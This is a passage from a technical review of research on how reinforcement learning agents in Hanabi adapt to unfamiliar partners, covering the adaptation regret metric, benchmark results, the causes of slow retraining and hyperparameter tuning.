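Here n is the number of partners, C_ij is the average score of partners i and j when they play together, and C̄ is the average of those scores over all pairings of different partners. D is 0 if every pair scores a perfect 25, and 1 if every pair scores nothing. The researchers assembled three sets of partners. In the middle one, the partners scored as follows with one another, in rounded points:

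| | IQL | IQL with other-play | VDN | VDN with other-play | Off-belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 24 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| IQL with other-play | 19 | 24 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| VDN | 20 | 15 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| VDN with other-play | 10 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| Off-belief | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

The diagonal gives each partner's self-play score. The other 20 entries average 9.55, so D = 1 − 9.55/25 = 0.62. The least diverse set, with D = 0.48, has two IQL agents, one VDN agent, one VDN agent with other-play and one off-belief agent. The most diverse set, with D = 0.78, has one IQL agent, one IQL agent with other-play, one VDN agent with other-play and two off-belief agents.

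D depends only on how the partners play with one another, so a diverse set may still include partners that suit a particular learner. In the table, the IQL partner, the VDN partner and the IQL partner with other-play score between 15 and 21 when paired with one another. An IQL learner will probably start fairly well with those three and badly with the other two.

### Adaptation regret

To put a number on adaptation, Nekoei and colleagues add up the points a learner loses while it is adapting. For learner i and partner j, the adaptation regret after T games is

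$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C^*_j - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C^t_{ij}\right]$$

where C*_j is an upper bound on the score anyone can reach with partner j, and C^t_ij is the learner's score in game t. The first term is what a perfect player would have collected over T games, and the second is what the learner can expect to collect.

An invented example illustrates the measure. The upper bound on the score is 25. Learner A scores 10 in its first game with a new partner and improves steadily to 20 over 10,000 games, while learner B improves steadily from 2 to 22. Both scores then stay constant. Over the first 10,000 games, A averages 15 points, so it loses 10 a game, or 100,000 in total. B averages 12, so it loses 13 a game, or 130,000 in total. After that, A loses 5 points a game and B loses 3. B therefore gains 2 points a game on A and needs another 15,000 games to close the gap of 30,000.

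| After game | A's score | B's score | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 18 | 18 | 88,000 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 22 | 100,000 | 130,000 |
| 25,000 | 20 | 22 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 22 | 300,000 | 250,000 |

B gains 20 points in the time A gains 10, and it plays better than A from game 8,000 on. But because B starts poorly, its regret is higher than A's until game 25,000. Regret combines the first-game score, the speed of improvement and the final level, so the better choice depends on how long the partnership will last. For a hundred games, A is clearly better even though it learns more slowly. Nekoei and colleagues warn that a very high or very low starting score can dominate the measure, so they also report plain scores at fixed points.

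The natural upper bound is the score of the best response to partner j, but finding that score means solving the problem the learner is working on. The researchers also consider the partner's self-play score, and say they settled on 25, the maximum in the game. A score of 25 may be impossible with some partners; one of the off-belief partners in the most diverse set scores only 21 with copies of itself. If the best possible score with some partner were 18, a learner that had adapted perfectly would still accumulate 7 points of regret per game.

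Fortunately, the bound doesn't affect comparisons between learners. Subtracting one learner's regret from another's with the same partner cancels it:

$$R_T(A,j) - R_T(B,j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C^t_{Bj} - C^t_{Aj}\right)\right]$$

With a bound of 22 in the example, the regrets at game 10,000 would be 70,000 and 100,000, still 30,000 apart. Changing the bound also leaves the gap unchanged when regret is a plain average over partners. Nekoei and colleagues found that replacing 25 with each partner's self-play score had a negligible effect on average regret. Differences between methods in total regret became easier to see, as expected when the totals shrink but the gaps between them don't.

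### What the learners did

In the main comparison, IQL and off-belief learning behaved much like A and B. The IQL learner had lower regret at first, but the off-belief learner later reached the highest score of the five, and its regret grew more slowly from then on.

With the two less diverse sets of partners, the off-belief learner was still behind the others after 20,000 games. It had also started from a much lower score, so the gap doesn't show that it learned more slowly. The most diverse set gives a fairer comparison because IQL and off-belief learning started level. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, and off-belief learning overtook it only after 200,000. Nekoei and colleagues conclude that plain IQL agents in most cases adapt as quickly as off-belief agents, even though off-belief agents have near-perfect cross-play with each other.

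Off-belief learning's higher final score is also less impressive than it seems, because every set of partners included at least one off-belief agent. Nekoei and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the off-belief learner.

The plain IQL and VDN learners did better than their counterparts trained with other-play. Other-play gives an agent no practice in changing conventions, so there was no strong reason to expect it to speed up adaptation. But the benchmark tested only one agent of each kind, so it doesn't establish that other-play slows adaptation.

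The learners' ranking changed from one set of partners to another, probably largely because of which agents were in each set. Three of the five partners in the least diverse set are IQL or VDN agents without other-play, which suits an IQL learner. The most diverse set has two off-belief agents that score 19 with each other.

Nekoei and colleagues averaged the scores at fixed points using an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the results. With five partners, this mostly removes the influence of the best and worst ones. The off-belief agent is likely to be the worst partner for an IQL learner and the best for an off-belief learner, so reducing its influence helps IQL and hurts off-belief learning. They report that the order of the methods was the same under a plain average, but that IQL's advantage looked clearer under the interquartile mean.

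### Samples, moves and games

Nekoei and colleagues give three different figures for how much experience the agents need to adapt. In the abstract, the agents need "millions of samples". In the results, they need "millions of episodes". In the conclusion, they can't adapt well in "less than thousands of episodes", even after tuning. Taken literally, the figure in the conclusion is about a thousand times lower than the one in the results.

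The first depends on whether a sample is a single move or a whole game. If it is a move, then at 65 moves per game, one million samples is about 15,000 games and five million is about 77,000. If it is a game, the first two descriptions mean the same thing.

The software these researchers use suggests that an episode is a whole game. A deep Q-learning agent stores its past experience in a replay buffer and samples from it at random for each update. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the SAD method, describes a buffer that holds an entire episode of up to 80 steps as one training sample. Nekoei and colleagues also give their buffer size in episodes and label the horizontal axes of their plots in episodes.

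The plots show scores against the number of games played, but they don't show that learners need millions of games to start cooperating well. The researchers compared scores after 0, 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 games, and followed the learners for up to ten million. The off-belief learner that began level with IQL was behind it after 20,000 games and ahead later, so 20,000 games were not enough. For the two more diverse sets, the plots of scores over ten million games run only from 22 to 24 points, so once a learner reaches that range, the remaining games can add at most two points.

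In one of the study's tuning experiments, an off-belief learner adapted to an IQL partner in runs of up to a million games. It started at roughly 10 points, about 15 short of the maximum, and its average regret over the run was roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points a game, depending on the settings. If it had stayed at its starting level for a quarter of the run, those games alone would have added 15 × ¼ = 3.75 points to the average, so it must have begun to improve well before game 250,000.

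The best estimate is therefore that these learners needed tens to hundreds of thousands of games for most of their improvement, and millions for the last point or two. "Thousands" is correct only as a lower limit. Even 20,000 games is about 1.3 million moves, and more than ten times the 1,858 human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released.

The values in the study's plots of total regret can't be points summed over every game. A learner that averages 24 points loses one point a game against a bound of 25, which comes to ten million over ten million games, but the plot that uses this bound runs only to 40,000. The researchers probably added one term for each evaluation, with many games between evaluations. The text also gives 25 as the bound for the main plot of total regret, but that plot runs to 17,500, the same scale as the appendix version that uses self-play scores as the bound.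 Neither problem affects the order of the learners, but readers can't use these totals to work out how many points a partnership would lose.

### Lifelong Hanabi

An earlier experiment appears to show much faster adaptation. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Lifelong Hanabi, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can learn from a series of partners without forgetting the earlier ones. The researchers trained an IQL agent with five frozen partners, one after another, then tested it with each of them, both immediately (zero-shot) and after a short period of fine-tuning with that partner (few-shot).

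They compared several ways to limit forgetting. Experience replay adds saved games with earlier partners to the current training. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier partners. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) adjusts any update that would increase the error on earlier partners' games. The table gives their results in Hanabi points, converted from fractions of 25.

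| Training with five partners | Zero-shot score | Few-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, no protection | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| With A-GEM | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| With experience replay | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| With elastic weight consolidation (online version) | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| All five partners at once | 17.5 | 19.3 |

Fine-tuning the agents with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, added about 2 to 5 points. With plain stochastic gradient descent, fine-tuning never added more than about a quarter of a point.

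The "few" in this few-shot test means few network updates, not few games. Nekoei and colleagues found a considerable difference between 10 and 50 updates and little benefit beyond 50. The learner had to collect 1,000 samples before the first update. If each sample was a single move, 1,000 would be about 15 games, and Lifelong Hanabi would have shown in 2021 that an agent can improve by several points in a few dozen games.

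The "samples" in *Lifelong Hanabi*'s settings were almost certainly whole games. According to Chandar Lab's code page, the researchers built their program on the code for other-play and SAD. *Simplified Action Decoder* gives the usual warm-up as 10,000 episodes, and *Lifelong Hanabi*'s settings list 10,000 "samples" for the same step in ordinary training. The few-shot test cut this to 1,000, so the learner played at least 1,000 games with each partner before its first update. More games came in during the updates, because the program ran 100 in parallel.

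A gain of several points from somewhat more than 1,000 games is still quick compared with the 2023 results. But the learner had already trained with all five partners, so the fine-tuning partly restored skills it had lost. Even after fine-tuning, most agents scored far below a good pair's 24 points.

Lifelong Hanabi also reports that training with the five partners, combined with experience replay, raised an IQL agent's average score with 20 unfamiliar agents from 8.2 to 16.3. These agents came from ten training methods, and the learner had no chance to adapt to them. Its self-play score fell from 23.9 to 20.9. Training with all five partners at once raised the score with unfamiliar agents to 17.9, about the same as the best SAD agent with other-play and the auxiliary task (17.8). A higher first-game score reduces regret from the start, so practice with several partners could reduce regret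 more than faster learning afterwards.

Too much practice with one partner may make a learner worse with future partners. When the learner began training with a new partner, its average score with future partners rose at first, then dropped as training continued. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that it was adapting too closely to the current partner. The 2023 benchmark wouldn't show this drop because it scores each learner only with the partner it is adapting to.

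### How much weight the numbers can bear

The evidence that adaptation takes tens of thousands of games or more comes mainly from the 2023 benchmark, which covers one game, played by two players. Nekoei and colleagues point out that regret extends easily to larger teams, but the number of possible partner groups grows quickly. Their partners were all neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they propose adding rule-based programs and imitations of human players. Such partners might be easier to adapt to if their hints follow more obvious rules, or harder if they play less consistently.

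Testing only one learner per method is a more serious weakness. The shaded bands on the plots show variation across the five partners, so they don't show how another agent trained by the same method would have done. Agents from different runs can vary a great deal, as the other-play agents tested by Sudhakar and colleagues did. Slow adaptation is a fairly safe finding, because all five learners were slow. The finer comparisons, such as IQL against off-belief learning or IQL with and without other-play, could easily change with a different agent from each method.

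The training program may have set a minimum on how many games adaptation took. The learners kept the settings from their original training, which the designers had chosen for learning Hanabi from scratch. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), the source of those settings, describes 80 parallel workers running 80 games each, or 6,400 games at once. With so many games running together, thousands finish before the learner has made much use of any of them. If the benchmark also kept SAD's warm-up of 10,000 games, the learners' weights didn't change at all during those games. Tuning some of these settings made adaptation faster, but Nekoei and colleagues still put the best result above a few thousand games.

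We can't judge from a learner that is unable to change in its first few thousand games whether a few dozen would be enough for an agent designed to learn quickly. Nekoei and colleagues were not surprised by the slow results, since none of the methods had a mechanism for learning to adapt quickly. The benchmark measured how well existing agents adapt through further training and was meant to encourage researchers to design better ones.

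No later study appears to have rerun the benchmark's few-shot test. Sudhakar and colleagues include four of the benchmark's five creators, yet they tested their text-reading agent R3D2 only on first-game play and left few-shot coordination to future work. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) also uses Hanabi to test first-game play, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores for teams of language models, including mixed teams. Dizdarević and colleagues connect their work to few-shot coordination, but their agents learn beforehand from a small sample of recorded human games and then meet partners that imitate people. This tests how much an agent can learn from limited records, not how quickly it improves by playing.

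There seems to be no published adaptation curve for the agents with the best current cross-play scores in Hanabi, such as R3D2 or IPPO with a large entropy bonus. These agents would probably start with higher scores than the learners of 2023, but it is unknown whether they would also improve faster.

*CooT* (2025) reports the closest later measurement, from Overcooked. Its agent improved with unfamiliar partners within the first 15 episodes and kept its gains for the rest of a 50-episode test. These results are averaged over five kitchens, with 10 to 15 partners in each. The Hanabi learners were still improving after 20,000 games, at least a thousand times as many episodes. However, the two figures come from different games, and the Overcooked agent adapts by reading a record of recent play, without changing its weights.

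## Why does retraining on a new partner need so much experience?

The Hanabi learners in the 2023 benchmark adapted by changing their networks' weights, which is slow even in tasks without partners. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) gives two general reasons. Each weight change has to be small, because a large one overwrites earlier learning. A generic neural network also starts with very weak assumptions about the patterns in its task, so it needs a lot of data to learn the right ones.

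A new partner adds other difficulties. Scores vary from deal to deal, misunderstandings cut games short, and one changed convention affects many situations at once. Earlier training may also have left the network harder to change. No published experiment appears to have separated these causes in partner adaptation, and some are much better supported than others.

### Corrections are small and travel back slowly

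Suppose the learner's old partner took a hint of "red" to mean "play your newest card", while the new partner takes it to mean "play a red card". The team has one life left, and the partner's newest card is a playable blue 1. The learner hints "red", the new partner plays a red card that doesn't fit on its stack, and the team scores zero. For simplicity, assume the team receives its whole score as one reward at the end of the game, with no discount and a learning rate of 0.1.

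With the old partner, the team usually finished on 20 points from here, so the learner values the red hint at 20. It values a hint of "one", which points directly at the blue 1, at 15, and we can assume that this is also its true value with the new partner. The game ends with the mistake, so there is no later value to add, and the Q-learning update is

$$20 + 0.1 \times (0 - 20) = 18$$

The red hint still looks better than the plain one, so the learner will give it again when the situation recurs. On its previous turn, the learner discarded a card to recover the hint token. The value of that discard depends on the best hint available afterwards. During the first game that was still 20, so the discard's value doesn't change. In the second game it is 18, and the update gives 20 + 0.1 × (18 − 20) = 19.8. If the same situation came up in every game, the estimates would change as follows:

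| After game | Hint "red" | Discard one turn earlier | Move two turns earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 18.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 16.20 | 19.80 | 20.00 |
| 3 | 14.58 | 19.44 | 19.98 |

After three lost games the learner switches to the plain hint, but its estimate for the discard is still 19.44 and the true value is now 15. Each further game removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate needs another 21 games to come within half a point. The effect of the mistake also reaches only one turn further back per game. A learner makes about 32 moves in a full game, so a mistake on its last move would take more than 30 games to affect its first move.

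Real programs learn faster than this example suggests. The benchmark's learners used R2D2, a form of deep Q-learning with a replay buffer, so one game can produce many corrections. Programs can also use multi-step targets, which add up the actual rewards over several moves before relying on an estimate. A single update can then carry a correction back several moves, but the targets vary more from one sample to the next, as Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The example is also too optimistic in one respect, because the same Hanabi position almost never occurs twice and the network has to generalise.

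A much larger learning rate would not solve the problem. With a rate of 1, the learner would give up the red hint after one failure, but it would also give up a good move after one unlucky loss. In a neural network, the weights used to estimate the value of the red hint are also used to estimate the values of thousands of other moves, so a large change would disturb those estimates too.

In Lifelong Hanabi, Nekoei and colleagues measured this trade-off with real partners. Fine-tuning worked much better with the Adam optimiser than with plain stochastic gradient descent. But after training with five partners in turn, without any protection against forgetting, the Adam learner's score with its earlier partners had fallen by an average of 15 points from its best, compared with fewer than 4 for the other learner.

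The two optimisers differ in more than step size, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Losing skill with earlier partners doesn't matter if the learner never meets them again, but the same large changes could damage skills it needs with every partner.

### Scores vary too much to compare policies quickly

Hanabi scores depend on the deal, so a learner that tries a new way of playing can't tell from a few final scores whether it has improved. Suppose it compares two policies by their average scores alone. The standard formula for the number of games needed with each is

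$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a single game's score and δ is the true difference between the policies. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference of 0.5 takes about 565 games with each policy, and a difference of 2 points takes about 36.

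Three points is a reasonable standard deviation for a competent pair's single-game scores. *Lifelong Hanabi* (Nekoei et al.) gives margins of 0.03 to 0.09 points for self-play scores averaged over 5,000 games. If these are standard errors, single-game scores had standard deviations of roughly 2 to 6 points. A mismatched pair's scores can vary much more. If the pair scores 20 in half its games and 0 in the other half because it loses all its lives, the standard deviation is 10.

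| True difference between policies | Games with each, standard deviation 3 | Games with each, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 63 |
| 2 points | 36 | 390 |
| 0.5 points | 565 | 6,300 |
| 0.1 points | 14,000 | 157,000 |

These figures illustrate what it takes to compare policies by final score alone. They are not a lower bound for a learner, because a learner also uses the rewards within each game. If a partner misreads a hint and the team loses a life, the learner has evidence against that hint one move later, however the cards dealt affect the final score.

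Noise is therefore a poor explanation for why a learner still misunderstands its partner after 20,000 games. It better explains why learning is slow near the end, when the learner is choosing between policies whose scores differ by a fraction of a point. As this would predict, the benchmark's learners spent most of their millions of games gaining the last point or two. No one has tested this explanation by varying the amount of noise in partner adaptation.

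*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added controlled noise to the observations and actions in three simulated single-agent control tasks. In the most difficult noisy settings, learning failed mainly because the value estimates became unstable. Noise can therefore disrupt learning itself, as well as make policies harder to compare.

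### Misunderstandings end the game early

If one move in four is a mistake that loses a life, the game ends after 12 moves on average instead of about 65. The learner then gets plenty of practice at the opening but very little at the later stages, where it would have to use the new partner's conventions with many cards already on the stacks.

Short games also make it harder to discover a better strategy by chance. Q-learning agents usually explore by choosing a random action now and then. If the learner does so on 10 per cent of its turns and picks from 20 possible actions, it will try any particular unusual move about once in 200 turns, or once in six full games.

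But some improvements need two unusual moves in a row. For example, the learner might have to recover a token by discarding a card it would normally keep, then spend the token on a hint it would normally avoid. The chance of making both moves at random on two given turns is 1 in 40,000, so the pair occurs about once in 1,300 full games, or once in 8,000 games that last only 12 moves.

This argument is an inference, and it applies more to some pairs than to others. The off-belief learner that started at roughly 10 points with an IQL partner must have lasted well into many of its games. The partner's hints also reveal part of its code in every game, even if the learner doesn't experiment.

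Poor performance is weak evidence of poor exploration, as an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues shows. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, and updated its network nine times for every time step. The agent learned badly, but when they gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same design and fresh weights, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough useful experience but had been unable to learn from it.

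In another of their tasks, an agent was rewarded only if it swung up a pole. One failing agent had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts without learning anything from them. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the stored games of a slow Hanabi learner.

### One convention affects almost every position

If a Hanabi team uses the ten kinds of hint equally often, a game with 25 hints has a 93 per cent chance of including a "red" hint. When the meaning of "red" changes, the likely contents of the players' hands change in almost every late position. The values of opening moves also change, because they depend on how well the players will communicate later.

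The learner could correct all these values quickly if its network stored the meaning of "red" in one place. Self-play doesn't encourage this, because the partner's code and the rules of the game never vary separately during training, so the same weights can end up encoding both. A correction for the new code may then fix only some of the wrong values and alter some that were already right. This explanation is plausible for the benchmark's learners, but no one has examined their networks to confirm it.

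Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a network that keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart. It has one task module, which the learner uses with everyone, and a separate partner module for each partner. The task module takes in the situation s and produces a probability for each action, along with a set of internal signals z. The partner module turns those signals into its own set of probabilities, and the agent multiplies the two together:

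$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\; g^t(a \mid s)\; g^p_i(a \mid z)$$

Here gᵗ is the task module, gᵖᵢ is the module for partner i, and Zᵢ rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Splitting the network doesn't guarantee that each module learns the right thing. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training whenever the task module departs from the agent's average behaviour across its n training partners:

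$$D(s) = \sum_a \left|\; g^t(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s)\; \right|$$

If the agent needs the same action with every partner, the task module learns to favour that action strongly. If half the partners call for one action and half for another, it learns to give each a probability of about 50 per cent.

An agent and its partner might have four levers to choose from. The first two are equally good, the other two are worthless, and the partner always pulls the first. A trained task module might give the levers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. A new partner module starts with 0.25 for each, so the agent already pulls a good lever 98 per cent of the time and only has to learn which one the partner prefers. Once the partner module's probabilities reach 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent pulls the first lever 87 per cent of the time.

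For each new partner, Shih and colleagues keep the trained task module, add a fresh partner module, and train both. They tested the method in three games:

- In the lever game, the good levers depended on which of four contexts the players were in.
- In the block game, one player saw a target pattern and had to show the other, through its own moves, where to put a block.
- The third game was a small version of Hanabi with one colour, two cards per hand and a maximum score of 5.

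The split network with the penalty generally adapted best in a comparison that included a single network shared by all partners, a split network without the penalty, and first-order MAML, which trains starting weights that should need only a few updates.

All the methods trained with the same partners, so the advantage can't come from more varied practice. The version without the penalty did worse, which suggests that what each module learns matters, as well as how the network is divided. These results are the best evidence from partner adaptation that tangled knowledge slows a learner down.

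The evidence, however, comes from very small games. The Hanabi agents trained with four partners and then played with four new ones. Their version of the game had only one colour, so no code could depend on the choice between colours. Shih and colleagues report learning curves rather than the number of games needed, so their results don't show how much time the method would save in full Hanabi.

Their theory also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choices in others. In Hanabi these choices are often related, which could make adaptation much faster. For example, a partner who once uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" will probably do so again in thousands of other positions.

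People seem to treat such conventions as separate from the task and to carry them over when the task changes. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play the lever game, then changed the game. On the first attempt, 22 of the 23 pairs matched when the two good levers were the same as before, but only 11 did when there were again two good levers but not the same two.

### Earlier training didn't reward quick learning

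Nekoei and colleagues attribute the slow adaptation to agents never being trained to adapt quickly. Self-play doesn't encourage this skill, because surprises are rare once an agent and its partner have settled on a code. An agent that could revise its reading of "red" after one surprise would therefore earn no more reward than one that couldn't.

Botvinick and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. After six rounds with the same pair, Harlow replaced both objects. The monkeys learned slowly at first, but after many pairs they needed only one try to know which object to choose in a new pair. They had learned that exactly one object in each pair hid food and that its position didn't matter. Botvinick and colleagues describe similar results with neural networks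 trained on a long series of related tasks. Slow learning across the series gives the network the assumptions it needs to learn each new task quickly.

For a Hanabi agent, the corresponding series would be many partners with different codes, and the agent would have to be rewarded for how well it plays with each partner after gaining experience with them. No learner in the 2023 benchmark was trained this way, so the benchmark couldn't test the explanation.

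Other evidence is mixed. The agent in *CooT*, which trained on records of play with many partners, did better than agents that adapted by fine-tuning, but it differed from them in several ways. In the comparison by Shih and colleagues, first-order MAML, which trains for quick learning, adapted less well than the split network. Training an agent to learn quickly may therefore help less than giving it the right structure.

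### Retraining can erase useful skills

Fine-tuning is supposed to save time because the learner already knows the game, but the learner loses that advantage if it forgets what it knows while adjusting to the new partner. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of forgetting in single-agent tasks in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task into situations close to the start, which the agent meets all the time, and those far from it, which the agent reaches only after dealing with the close ones. While the agent practises the close situations, the changes to its weights can ruin its play in the far ones.

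One of their tests was a robot task with four stages: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, removing a bolt from a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. The agent had already learned the last two stages and had to learn the first two. With plain fine-tuning, it lost the later skills before it could reach the stages that needed them, and it did no better than an agent trained from scratch. When the researchers penalised the agent for changing its behaviour in situations saved from the original training, it completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts.

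In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, one agent scored about 5,000 points before fine-tuning and rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning made it worse. A method called kickstarting, which penalises the agent for departing from its old policy in the situations it currently encounters, raised its score to more than 10,000.

A Hanabi learner whose games end after a dozen moves is in a similar position to the robot. Its recent experience is mostly openings, and as it learns from them it may lose its skill at late play. Forgetting may therefore make the problem of short games worse.

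The Hanabi learners can't have lost everything, however. Nekoei and colleagues found earlier training crucial in Lifelong Hanabi and describe starting from random weights as very hard, whereas plain fine-tuning in the robot task gave no advantage over starting from scratch. The 15-point drop with earlier partners shows that partner training causes forgetting, but not how much of the loss was general skill and how much was knowledge of particular codes.

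Protecting against forgetting is also harder with a new partner. The robot's old skills were all still correct, but the Hanabi learner needs to change some of its old habits. Kickstarting would penalise it for giving up the red hint. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protecting a poor policy can prevent improvement, and they leave to future work the question of how to decide which behaviour to keep.

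### Long training can make a network harder to change

A network may also keep its old skills but become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by updating a robot agent's network 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then letting it train normally. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more data points. They attribute the damage to overfitting, in which a network fits its early data so closely that it can't make good use of later data.

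To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's weights while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the average score of one standard method from 501 to 656. Resets are awkward to use with a new partner because the learner needs a large store of relevant experience to recover from them, and at first it has played hardly any games with that partner. Nikishin and colleagues also note that the temporary drop in performance after each reset may be undesirable when the aim is to minimise regret, which is what the Hanabi benchmark measures.

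Later work has looked for measurable changes inside the network. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a shift from explanations based on early overfitting to ones based on inactive neurons, growing weights and less varied internal features. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *AltNet* (2025) describes it as not precisely known.

The experiment most relevant to fine-tuning comes from Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to move through a simulated maze using a fixed set of recorded data, for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million updates. The agents then scored about the same. But when they went on to learn by acting in the maze, those with more earlier training improved less, and the two that had trained longest barely improved. Their networks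 also had fewer active neurons.

This result alone doesn't show that inactive neurons were the cause, since longer training changes many things about a network. Huang and colleagues therefore took a fresh network, temporarily froze some of its neurons at their starting values, and trained it to copy the old agent's behaviour. They then continued training with the new network. Across 16 tasks, this raised the total final score by 35 per cent with one learning method and 20 per cent with another. The improvement supports the idea that the old network itself was limiting the agents' performance.

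Hanabi agents also train long after their scores level off, so they may have the same problem. The evidence from multi-agent learning is limited and mostly concerns changes of task rather than partner. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026), a study of drone networks, says applications to multi-agent coordination are sparse and suggests that agents may overfit to the first coordination patterns they learn.

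In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained teams on a series of tasks and then returned them to the first one. The teams failed to regain their earlier performance and did worse than teams trained from scratch with the same amount of training. Many of their neurons had large weights but received only tiny corrections. When the researchers created more such neurons in a simple matrix game, the team's errors grew, so these neurons can cause poor learning.

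It is doubtful how much this applies to the Hanabi benchmark. Liu and colleagues found the neurons mostly in the mixing network, which combines the agents' separate values into one team value during training. The Hanabi learners adapted by independent Q-learning, which has no mixing network.

In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark where agents learn a sequence of cooperative tasks, plasticity also declined, but much less than in earlier single-agent studies, even after more than ten billion steps. Its designers suspect that giving each task its own output layer protected the agents. That would fit the results of Shih and colleagues, whose agents had a separate module for each partner.

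The Hanabi learners eventually scored well even with the more diverse sets of partners, so their earlier training may have slowed their learning but did not prevent it.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The causes are hard to separate because they affect one another. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the randomness of an agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could help preserve it in easier ones. An experiment that changes only the learning rate or only the amount of exploration may therefore change several causes at once.

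Researchers could test whether a lack of skill explains the slow adaptation by pairing a self-play Hanabi agent with a copy of itself that has red and blue swapped throughout, as in other-play. The agent could match its self-play score by making the same swap in its own play, so it would already have the skill it needed and would only have to revise its conventions. If it still took tens of thousands of games to adapt, a lack of skill could not be the reason. Researchers could then swap more colours and see whether the time needed grew with the number of changed conventions.

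The test that Nikishin and colleagues used on their robot would show whether a slow Hanabi learner's problem lies in its experience or in its network. The test would train a fresh network on the games the slow learner had stored. If the fresh network learned to play well with the partner, the slow learner's experience was adequate and the problem was in its network. If it failed, the games probably lacked the situations that mattered. The test would need many stored games, because the fresh network would first have to learn Hanabi itself.

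Other experiments would each target one cause:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow corrections | Use multi-step targets that reach further back | The learner needs fewer games, and its opening play improves sooner |
| Noisy scores | Subtract the score of a strong pair on the same deal from each final score | The last two points take fewer games |
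| Poor exploration | Add the partner's games with its own copy to the learner's stored experience | The learner stops losing games early much sooner |
| No reward for quick learning | Train two identical networks with the same partners, rewarding only one for its score after several games with each | That network adapts faster to new partners |
| Forgetting | Start some of the practice games from late positions | The learner keeps its late-game skill and adapts faster |
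| Loss of plasticity | Compare agents with equal scores but different amounts of earlier training | Agents with less training adapt faster |

Subtracting a strong pair's score would not change which policy is best, because the learner cannot affect the deal. It would remove only the variation caused by some deals being easier than others, and the variation caused by the learner's own misunderstandings would remain.

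Starting from late positions would help with both exploration and forgetting. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to test the learner's late play before and after it trains with the new partner. If its late play was good at first and got worse during training, the learner forgot some of what it knew. If its late play with the new partner was poor from the beginning, the learner never had the skill this partner required.

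## How much does tuning hyperparameters help, and where does it stop?

Nekoei and colleagues also tested whether the Hanabi learners would adapt faster with different hyperparameters from those used in their original training. Some changes helped, but even the best-tuned learners needed thousands of games or more. In later Overcooked experiments, where the learner had only 50 episodes with its new partner, tuning made almost no difference.

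### Four settings and two pairings

A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher chooses because the training program doesn't learn it. Nekoei and colleagues varied four of them: the number of threads playing games in parallel, the size of the replay buffer, the learning rate, and the batch size, which is the number of stored games the program uses for one update. They started from the values used for off-belief learning and tested an IQL learner with an off-belief partner and an off-belief learner with an IQL partner.

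| Setting | Original value | Values tested | Best for IQL learner, off-belief partner | Best for off-belief learner, IQL partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 80 | 5 to 160 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Replay buffer (games) | 100,000 | 20,000 to 150,000 | about 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Learning rate | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.25 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size (games) | 128 | 8 to 1,024 | the smaller the better | about 256 |

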